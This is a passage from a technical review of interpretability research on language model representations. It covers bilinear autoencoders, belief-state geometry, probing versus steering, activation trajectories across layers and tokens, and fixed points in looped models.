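One alternative is to change the basic unit so that it can represent a whole subspace. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, used quadratic functions of the activity for this purpose. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed the method further. In the simplest useful case, one unit computes

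z = (w₁ · h)² + (w₂ · h)²

where w₁ and w₂ are two directions. If these are the axes of the weekday circle, then z = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every day. A single unit can therefore respond to weekdays in general, although its strength does not reveal which day it is. To find the day, a researcher projects the activity onto w₁ and w₂. Training decides which squares belong together, so there is no need to regroup atoms afterwards.

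A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs hhᵀ, the table of products of all pairs of coordinates of a state h, instead of h itself. This table is the same for h and −h, so the method cannot distinguish a state from its negative.

Dooms and colleagues tested three versions on a small Qwen 3.5 model, in which each unit had one square, a few squares, or no limit on the number of squares. Reconstructions improved from each version to the next, but the units with no limit spread over so many dimensions that they were hard to interpret. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the units in the version with a few squares. One of these units responded to the word "drug" and arranged the word's uses between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

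The individual units were still unstable, agreeing by only 15 to 50 per cent between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties. The subspaces they covered together agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. The method therefore makes it easier to find a manifold but does not determine how to divide the activity into units. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested how changing or removing these units affects the model's behaviour. Unlike some newer autoencoders, their method also does not use the order of tokens, so it can find the plane in which a state moves but not the path the state takes.

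## Transformers that track beliefs about hidden states

Researchers who know the rules of the process that produces a model's training data can calculate in advance which states an ideal predictor would pass through and how each symbol would change its state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from such a process.

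### How an ideal predictor updates its belief

The process is a hidden Markov model. It is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it may change state, and then it emits a symbol. An observer sees only the symbols. To predict them as well as possible, the observer needs a probability for each hidden state and must update these probabilities after every symbol. The list of probabilities is called a belief state.

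Suppose there are two hidden states. State 1 emits the symbol A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the opposite. The observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees an A. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the symbol, which gives (0.4, 0.1), and rescales the result to sum to 1, which gives (0.8, 0.2).

If the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9, the probability of state 1 at the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The belief before the next symbol is therefore (0.74, 0.26), and the probability that this symbol is an A is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) separates the belief after one symbol from the belief before the next, because interventions on the two need different targets.

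Shai and colleagues combine the two steps in one rule,

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where η is the old belief written as a row, x is the new symbol and **1** is a column of ones. The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x. For A, the rows of this matrix are (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18). A second A takes (0.8, 0.2) to (0.592, 0.052), or (0.92, 0.08) after rescaling.

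The first A raised the probability of state 1 by 0.3 and the second by only 0.12, so a symbol's effect depends on the current belief. The order of the symbols also matters, since the probability of state 1 is 0.42 after AB and 0.58 after BA.

### A fractal in the residual stream

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, called a simplex, whose corners represent certainty about one state. In the main experiment, the process stayed in its state with probability 0.9, and each state had its own most likely symbol, which it emitted with probability 0.85. Updating on a symbol maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. The next symbol shrinks that copy again, so there are nine copies after two symbols and 27 after three. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach therefore form a fractal.

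The transformer had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it was trained only to predict the next symbol. Shai and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the ideal belief from the residual stream. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A projection from 64 dimensions might produce an interesting shape by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its link to the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the model's predictions improved.

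### Belief and next-symbol prediction

Even with these controls, the fractal might only show that the model represents its own output, because in this process the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief exactly.

The researchers therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and so does an observer who knows that the second comes next. But their beliefs differ, because they expect the predictable bit at different times. If the model discarded this difference, its later predictions would be worse.

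The distances between the model's representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. No single layer contained the full geometry, which appeared only when the researchers joined the activity of all the layers. This is compatible with the theory, since the last layer needs only enough information to predict the next symbol. So a list of features for one layer would miss part of the belief.

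The theory does not require a linear code either. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Ordinary training evidently favours the linear solution here.

### A probe that reads but cannot steer

The 2024 study did not test whether the model uses the belief directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same trained network. A probe fitted by ordinary regression recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but pushing the activity along the probe's directions had virtually no effect on the output. A probe fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, was less accurate, but pushing the activity along its directions changed the output mostly as the theory predicts.

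The difference comes from how regression sets its weights. On each principal component of the activity, the weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the belief, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a component that the model uses has c = 0.5 and σ² = 1, and a faint component that it ignores has c = 0.0001 and σ² = 0.000001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 100, so the probe points almost entirely along the faint component. With λ/n = 0.01, they are about 0.5 and 0.01. In the real network, a single component with almost no variance held 91.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

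Testing on held-out sequences would not have revealed the problem, because the ordinary probe was still about ten times more accurate on them than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by how well the probe steered the model, and the resulting plane was fairly close to one found by optimising interventions directly.

The network therefore uses a plane that represents its belief, which is stronger evidence than the original fit. But the triangle looks distorted in that plane, and some of the fine detail in the original fractal seems to come from faint activity that hardly affects the output.

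### How attention replaces a recurrent update

Each belief is computed from the one before it, so the update rule is recurrent. A recurrent network can apply such a rule directly, but a transformer layer has to process all positions in parallel. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry in both architectures, sometimes in fewer dimensions than an ordinary hidden Markov model would need.

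Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer tracks beliefs about hidden states within the limits of its architecture. Its attention starts from the belief an observer would have before seeing any symbols. It then adds a correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only one in the sequence, and gives older symbols less weight.

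In the two-state example, the latest symbol contributes +0.3 to the probability of state 1 if it is an A and −0.3 if it is a B. Each further step back multiplies the contribution by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because the process may have changed state since then. For two symbols, the results compare as follows:

| Sequence | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.04 | 0.92 |
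| AB | 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.44 | 0.42 |
| BA | 0.5 − 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.56 | 0.58 |
| BB | 0.5 − 0.24 − 0.3 = −0.04 | 0.08 |

The sum keeps the sequences in the right order but can give impossible probabilities, because it ignores how the effect of one symbol depends on the others. In the trained transformers, activity after attention formed a different fractal, close to the one these sums predict. The MLP then transformed it into the correct shape, a step that Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe.

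Their equations also predicted the attention pattern and the vectors that attention adds for each symbol. The most telling prediction is for a process that usually changes state. If the process in our example had only a 0.1 probability of staying in the same state, the factor of 0.8 would become −0.8, so a symbol's effect would change sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce this pattern. As expected, transformers with one head did worse on such processes. Transformers with two heads used one for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones. The equations fit the activity best when the symbols were only moderately informative about the hidden state.

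The belief therefore does trace a path over tokens, but a one-layer transformer does not compute each belief from the previous one, because later positions have no access to the finished belief. Editing the belief at one position would change the prediction there but not the next belief, whereas in a recurrent network the change would carry over. Deeper transformers can pass beliefs from lower layers to later positions.

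Two directions are enough to locate a belief in the triangle, and a good linear probe can find them, but we can't work out from them alone how the next symbol will move the belief. If the two-state process stayed put with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the same directions could represent the belief, but a second A would move state 1 from 0.8 to 0.84 rather than to 0.92. The difference lies in how quickly attention fades with distance and in the nonlinear function the MLP applies to the sum. We also need the model's own rule, not just the ideal one, to know what it will do with unfamiliar input. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory of ideal prediction does not predict how a model generalises to sequences it never saw in training.

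### Several hidden processes at once

A simplex for anything like natural language would have far more dimensions than a residual stream. A model could save space by keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the world. Suppose its beliefs about two independent processes, each with two hidden states, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). The joint belief lists all four combinations, (0.48, 0.32, 0.12, 0.08), and takes three dimensions because the numbers add up to 1. Storing the two beliefs separately takes only two dimensions and loses no information.

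Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained a transformer on a single stream that combined five processes, with a separate token for each combination of their outputs. Nothing in the 432 tokens indicated that there were five processes. Representing a joint belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, while representing a separate belief about each would take ten in total. After training, 11 principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, and the beliefs about different processes lay in subspaces that were almost at right angles.

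The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer could no longer tell whether a token was genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five processes, so storing them separately loses information. Early in training, the models still used about ten dimensions. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. The models thus seem to learn separate subspaces first, even when that is not the best solution.

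These subspaces are a poor match for sparse autoencoders because a belief is never absent, since even complete uncertainty is a position in the simplex. Overlap between beliefs is also useful and should not be removed, because similar beliefs lead to similar predictions.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies processes that take each other's outputs as inputs. A transformer trained on the outputs of two such processes still represented its beliefs about them separately. Replacing its belief about one process with a belief from another sequence closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the unchanged prediction and the intended one, although some other pairs of processes were harder to steer. With five such processes in a ring, separate beliefs need at most 40 dimensions, while a joint belief needs up to 59,048. The networks' activity closely followed the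 prediction for separate beliefs.

Separating the beliefs depends on seeing every process's output. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid the output of one of two processes. An observer then has to infer the hidden process from the other, which links the two beliefs. The number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance rose from 16 to 27 on average, even though the model had fewer symbols to predict.

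### Beliefs in large language models

All these transformers were small and learned from artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had no extra training, so they had to infer each process from the letters alone. Linear probes read the ideal belief from the language models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the activity predicted beliefs better than the correct next-letter probabilities did.

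Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activity at the last ten positions with the activity that their regression assigned to a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this made the model's predictions match the new belief about as well as an unedited model's predictions match the true one. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect. The intervention largely avoids the problem that ordinary probes can rely on a faint component of the activity, because they found its directions by predicting activity from beliefs, which would give such a component little weight. But every belief includes a next-letter prediction, and they could not establish whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

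Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, interpret similar evidence differently. They too could read the belief triangle from a language model, Qwen-3-1.7B. In some early layers, the belief was easy to read, but even replacing the layer's entire activity at the same position did not steer the prediction. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, they could read the belief well with a probe, but every intervention failed. Across the processes they tested, editing worked best on the representation of a simpler predictor, which takes a weighted combination of the last few symbols. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use a limited window of recent symbols and do not carry out the ideal recurrent update.

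The two studies disagree more about how the model computes the subspace than about what it contains. In the two-state example, a symbol ten steps back contributes only about a tenth as much to the attention sum as the latest one. A belief based on a short window is therefore close to the exact belief, so a probe with an R² of 0.9 could hardly distinguish the two. The results of Balcells and colleagues also fit this reading, because one of their best models typically predicted only about as well as an observer who used the last three to five letters.

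Natural text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) planted a hidden variable with eight states in generated text and trained a student model on it. The student's residual stream contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. A control model's activity did not track the belief, though it still revealed the current state more often than chance. The planted variable used directions that occur in ordinary language, so a model can recognise a state without tracking the probabilities of all eight.

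Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B, where none had been planted. The method groups atoms whose directions share a subspace and checks whether their combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape. Tiling can also produce such a shape, so Levinson tested whether a position in the simplex predicts the next token better than any single atom does. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test, one for positions near the corners and the other for positions in the interior.

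Only one of the five also responded well to steering. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, but an automatic judge could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Its steering score was 0.42, against 0.36 for the best of three random groups. It also beat the single atoms only near the corners. A genuine belief should have its clearest advantage in the interior, where the model is uncertain and no single atom describes the mixture.

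## Paths through layers and tokens in language models

Researchers often describe a language model's activity as a trajectory, which can mean either the path of a single token through the layers or the path from token to token at one layer. Unlike the two-neuron circuit, neither path follows a single fixed rule for how the current state changes, so terms such as "attractor" do not automatically apply.

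Each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes from layer to layer. Suppose the residual stream is a single number. Layer 1 moves it halfway towards 1, and layer 2 moves it halfway towards −1. The state 1 is a fixed point of layer 1, but layer 2 moves it to 0. Still, each layer halves the distance between any two states, so after both layers they are four times closer together. Layers can therefore pull different states onto a common path even if that path never settles at a fixed point. In an ordinary transformer, "attractor-like" usually has to mean this weaker kind of convergence, and the best test is to push the activity off its path and see whether it returns.

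From one token to the next, the weights stay the same, but the current vector is only part of the state. If we change the activity at layer 20 for one token, this can affect later tokens only through attention in higher layers or by altering which token the model samples and then receives as input.

### Rotation and recovery across layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as steps in time. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 passages, twice in each of the 32 layers. They then plotted each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates against its rate of change over the 64 snapshots. The resulting paths circled 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers.

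This rotation largely follows from the choice of axes. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot while the value rises, because its rate of change is positive, and left in the lower half while the value falls. A smooth signal therefore completes one turn every time it rises and falls, whatever the cause. Shuffling is a poor control for ordinary smooth fluctuation because it makes the signal jagged. Smooth fluctuation can also produce misleading circles in principal component analysis.

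Their second experiment is more informative because it changed the activity. They replaced the stream's state with points from a grid on the plane of the first two principal components, then followed the activity through the next 12 snapshots. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activity tended to return towards its usual path. After changes at layer 0 or layer 31, it often ended up far from that path. However, the test used a single sentence, and each replacement erased the part of the state outside the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts accept that the model might respond differently to subtler changes.

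Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, later calculated how very small pushes travel through three language models. In Llama, the effect of a push at the first layer was concentrated in about seven dimensions by the last layer, as measured by effective rank, which is high when many directions carry a similar share of the effect. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. Since the architecture was the same, training must have caused the fall. The measure describes very small pushes on one text at a time, and the important directions can differ between texts, so an effective rank of 42 does not mean that the model uses only 42 features.

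They also found that early layers mostly rotate small pushes, while late layers come closer to stretching or shrinking them along fixed axes. About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues were complex, which indicates rotation. This result is less telling because a random matrix of this size has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99 per cent of its eigenvalues are complex too.

If the layers did nearly the same thing, one rule might describe them all. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) fitted a single linear map to the steps between layers for each of 57 exam subjects. Given the true state at one layer, these maps predicted the state at the next with an average error of 18 per cent. On five of the subjects, the error was 19 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent for predicting no change. The maps are therefore accurate mostly because each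 layer usually changes the stream only a little. Subjects in the same broad category also tended to have similar maps, but this correlation could partly reflect their shared vocabulary.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) reports "attractor-like" convergence in three small models. Across 150 short prompts, those from the same category, such as animals or vehicles, became more tightly grouped in the middle and late layers. The effect disappeared in models with random weights, so it depends on training. But Pandey and colleagues measured grouping by subtracting the average distance within a category from the average distance to other prompts, and this difference doubles if every state doubles in length. Fernando and Guitchounts found that activity grows over the layers, which could therefore raise the measure. Pandey and colleagues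 also compared different prompts without pushing any of them off its path, so their result shows grouping by meaning but does not show an attractor.

### Judging answers by their paths

A path through the layers might also reveal whether a model is processing a correct answer. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, gave language models a question together with one possible answer. At every token and layer, they recorded the displacement

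d(ℓ) = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)

They then trained an LSTM to judge from the sequence of displacements whether the answer was correct. A probe trained on a single state can rely on an answer's wording or topic. Subtracting each layer's state from the next should remove much of this information, because it changes little between layers.

Simple measures of the path, such as its speed and curvature, did not predict correctness consistently. The LSTM did better. The following table shows the average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on benchmarks that the classifier had not seen in training, in per cent:

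| Training benchmark | Linear probe on one layer | LSTM on states | LSTM on displacements | Displacements without their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 69.9 | 76.8 | 72.7 |

Accuracy fell by 4 to 6 percentage points when the classifier did not use the order of the displacements, but that classifier was also of a different type, which could explain part of the drop. Using displacements instead of states clearly helped only on OpenBookQA, and it made results worse on ARC-Challenge. Much of the advantage over the linear probe therefore seems to come from reading many layers and tokens with a more powerful classifier.

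A classifier could add up the displacements to recover every state relative to the unknown starting point, though the LSTM seems not to do this well in practice. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that motion alone does not determine the computation. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" if a certain coordinate is positive. A displacement of +1 changes the answer if the coordinate starts at −0.5, but not if it starts at −3.

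The researchers therefore combined Damirchi and colleagues' motion classifier with two limited descriptions of the state: which of 128 learned regions the final token's activity fell into, and the direction of the activity, but not its length, at six middle-to-late layers. After training on ARC-Challenge, the combined classifier chose the correct answer in 75.2 per cent of cases on other reasoning benchmarks, compared with 63.2 per cent for the motion classifier alone and 64.1 per cent for a linear probe. When trained on each of the other five benchmarks, the motion classifier alone beat the probe by 3 to 13 points, and the combined classifier beat both.

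A still simpler method is to choose the answer to which the language model assigns the highest probability. This method was right in 55.1 per cent of cases across the reasoning benchmarks, far less often than the combined classifier. But it did better than the combined classifier on three of four factual tests. On one based on news articles, it picked the true statement 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the classifier.

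These results are all correlations, since neither study changed a model's path to see whether its reasoning improved or failed. The researchers also supplied the answers that the classifiers classified, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would detect mistakes in reasoning that a model writes itself.

### Do paths straighten over a sentence?

The best-known finding about paths over tokens is that a sentence's path becomes straighter in the middle layers. Hosseini and Fedorenko reported this in 2023, after neuroscientists had found something similar in the human visual system. A straight path could help a model predict the next state by continuing the line. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether straightness is related to the model's predictions.

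If x_k is the activity at token k, each step is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

c_k = arccos( v_k · v_{k+1} / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_{k+1}‖) )

The angle between consecutive steps is 0 degrees for a straight line and 90 degrees for a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last. If the states themselves are unrelated, the angle is about 120 degrees. To see why, suppose the states are independent, with mean zero and mean squared length s. Then (x₂ − x₁) · (x₃ − x₂) averages −s, because only the term −x₂ · x₂ has a nonzero average. Each step has a mean squared length of 2s, so the cosine is about −½.

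Extending a path along its last step only helps predict the next one if the angle between the steps, c, is below 90 degrees. If the steps have equal lengths, the best such prediction is cos(c) times the last step, which points backwards at 120 degrees. A path can therefore become straighter than chance and still be useless for extrapolation.

Two findings seem to contradict straightening but don't rule it out, since straightening is greatest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) analysed the last layer of two Llama models as they wrote out their reasoning and found an average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation, but the corresponding angle of 114 degrees is close to the value for unrelated states. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*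 (2026) reports almost no persistence of direction from word to word in the layer used for prediction, as in a random walk.

Straightening depends on the text making sense. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, found much less straightening in Gemma 2 27B when they shuffled the tokens in each passage. They also gave the model random walks on a grid of 36 words, where each word could be followed only by a neighbour. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model learned which words were neighbours, and its paths over new five-word walks became straighter. But in question-and-answer tasks with a few examples, straightness did not correspond to whether the model could solve the task, so straightening is not a general sign that a model has understood its context. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained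 processing dynamics* (2026) found that paths also straighten briefly at the end of a sentence, before a large change at the next word.

King and colleagues compared curvature with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper bends went with higher entropy. The correlation was at most about 0.15, so curvature accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in entropy, but it correlated with entropy more strongly than the length of the states or the distance between them did. The correlation developed during training, as the paths became straighter.

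They then pushed the activity at single tokens, using 300 small pushes for each one. When the pushes lay in the plane of the last two steps, those that increased the curvature also tended to increase the entropy. Pushes in random directions, or along the main principal components of the activity, showed no reliable relationship. This contrast partly follows from the geometry, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the path has a special role. A small push changes the curvature only through the part that lies in the plane, but it can change the entropy through any of the other dimensions. In a random push, those other effects hide the relationship. Within the plane, bending the path consistently raised the entropy, which is more informative than the contrast.

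In a final experiment, King and colleagues trained small models with a penalty that made the paths straighter or more curved. Models with straighter paths were slightly more certain, but they did not predict the text any better. The entropy comparison used only sentences on which the penalty had changed the curvature as intended. Together, these experiments suggest that curvature affects a model's confidence, but they do not show that the model predicts the next token by continuing a line.

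### Separating old information from new

A sparse autoencoder ignores the order of tokens during training, so it cannot learn that some information persists while other information changes with every word. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this is a poor match for language. The training objective adds up a separate loss for each token, which amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the number of active features does not depend on the position in the text.

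Neither assumption held in the language models they studied. Given 500 tokens of context, activity at earlier tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in activity at the current token. The intrinsic dimension also grew with the length of the context, so a top-k autoencoder, which uses the same number of atoms for every token, may have too few for tokens late in a text. Despite the assumption of independence, features that persist across tokens in the model can also persist in an autoencoder that reconstructs each state accurately. But training does not reward the autoencoder for representing them consistently from one token to the next.

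Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activity at token t into two parts:

x_t = D(p_t + n_t)

Here D is a dictionary of atoms, p_t contains the strengths that the method can predict from earlier tokens, and n_t contains the new strengths. An attention layer calculates p_t, and a sparse autoencoder finds n_t in what is left. Only n_t has to be sparse. Suppose a story's topic has a strength of 3 for 100 tokens. The usual penalty adds 3λ to a standard autoencoder's loss at every token, or 300λ in total. The temporal version can incur the penalty when the topic first appears and then carry the topic forward in p_t, which isn't penalized.

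The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on a billion tokens of activity from Gemma 2 2B, and the two reconstructed that activity about equally well. They then analysed 50 stories with clearly separate events. The predictable part of the code was similar for tokens within the same event and different across events. Standard autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by word, so one "and" resembled another "and" from a different part of the story.

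They also used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the standard features matched the misleading one. The standard autoencoder may still have kept the correct reading, since it rebuilt the activity about as well. The information may have been spread over its atoms in a way that this comparison did not detect, as with the curved shapes that sparse autoencoders dilute.

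A method designed to find slowly changing information will find more of it. A useful baseline would be to average a standard autoencoder's features over recent tokens, which would also bring out slow changes. The case for the temporal version is stronger because, as King and colleagues report, editing the predictable part also changed the model's next-token predictions. The method still produces a list of features, but it separates what a token adds from what the context had already established. It does not describe the rule the model uses to update that context.

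### Models that repeat the same layers

Some newer language models, called looped models, apply the same group of layers many times before they produce a token. They come much closer to a dynamical system in the neuroscientist's sense. If Φ is the effect of the whole group and e is the input text, the state follows

h(t+1) = Φ(h(t), e)

where t counts repeats. Since Φ does not change, a state that satisfies h = Φ(h, e) really is a fixed point.

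Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model, Huginn, and examined how its states moved over up to 128 repeats. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point. For others, it seemed to orbit, as it did for the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. A few states drifted steadily in one direction. States generally took longer to settle for important parts of a question. The same patterns appeared when the researchers started the model from different random states, which is good evidence that the patterns came from the model's dynamics rather than the starting point.

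The orbits are harder to interpret, because they come from a few examples plotted on principal components. A slow spiral can also look like an orbit. If each repeat turns the state by 30 degrees and brings it 5 per cent closer to a fixed point, the state completes a full circle after 12 repeats but is still 54 per cent as far from the fixed point as at the start. After 128 repeats, only about 0.1 per cent of the distance remains.

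*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied four looped models on 256 maths problems. In three of the models (Huginn, Parcae and a modified Llama), the states quickly approached fixed points and rarely showed other kinds of long-term behaviour. In the fourth, Ouro, the states kept drifting.

Activity can keep changing inside a group of layers even when the group as a whole has reached a fixed point. Suppose we repeat the two layers from the beginning of this section, one of which moves the state halfway towards 1 and the other halfway towards −1. Starting from 1, the state after each layer is 1, 0, 0.5, −0.25, 0.375 and so on, and it settles into alternating between ⅓ and −⅓. Each layer's output therefore settles to its own value, although neither value is a fixed point of that layer alone. Blayney and colleagues found the same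 kind of cycle in real looped models, and each layer's attention pattern settled as the cycle did. In most of the models, one pass through the cycle resembled the sequence of stages in an ordinary transformer, such as first mixing information between tokens and later refining the prediction.

Whether a model settles depends partly on whether it receives the input text again at every repeat. In a linear approximation,

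h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Be

If all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size, the state approaches (I − A)⁻¹Be, where I is the identity matrix. This endpoint depends on the text but not on the starting state. If a model forgot its starting state without receiving the text again, every question would lead to the same endpoint. In Blayney and colleagues' tests of untrained models, no version without the repeated input was stable. For the modified Llama, the largest eigenvalue was 0.48 in size, so in this approximation less than 0.3 per cent of a difference in that direction would remain after eight repeats.

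Researchers disagree about whether looped models should have fixed points. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes one group that uses a small, fixed number of repeats and another that trains models to settle to a fixed point so they can run for longer. Blayney and colleagues found preliminary evidence that models that settle behave more predictably when they run for more repeats than they did in training.

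### Reading reasoning that is not written out

Looping lets a model do more computation on a question without writing intermediate steps, so people cannot check its reasoning by reading the text. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a stable fixed point as a sign that the reasoning is complete. An observer could use this sign to decide when to examine the state, but not to judge whether the answer is right. The mice described earlier sometimes settled at a stable point that led to the wrong movement, and a language model could likewise settle on a wrong answer.

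If a looped model settles to a fixed point, a list of features at each layer of the loop could describe the final state well, but it would not show which intermediate conclusions came first or what would have changed the outcome. Researchers could track the features from one repeat to the next, which is easier to interpret than tracking them across ordinary layers because each repeat uses the same weights. They could also change a feature partway through and see whether the state returns to the same fixed point or moves to another. If it returns, the change had no lasting effect on the conclusion, even if the feature was easy to interpret.

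The path may not be necessary for the answer. *Solve the Loop* (2026) introduces models that start from a proposed output and use a solver to find a nearby fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* describes training a second model to predict the fixed point directly when processing a prompt, instead of repeating the loop. Two models could therefore reach similar final states by very different routes, just as networks with different mechanisms can produce similar trajectories. Describing the intermediate states would explain how one model found its answer, but the other might have no corresponding steps to read.

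States that orbit or drift pose a different problem, because a snapshot depends on when the observer takes it. Geiping and colleagues suggest that a steady drift could help a model count its repeats. They base this on the shape of a few paths, but researchers could test it by moving the state forwards or backwards along the drift and checking whether the model behaves as if it had completed more or fewer repeats.
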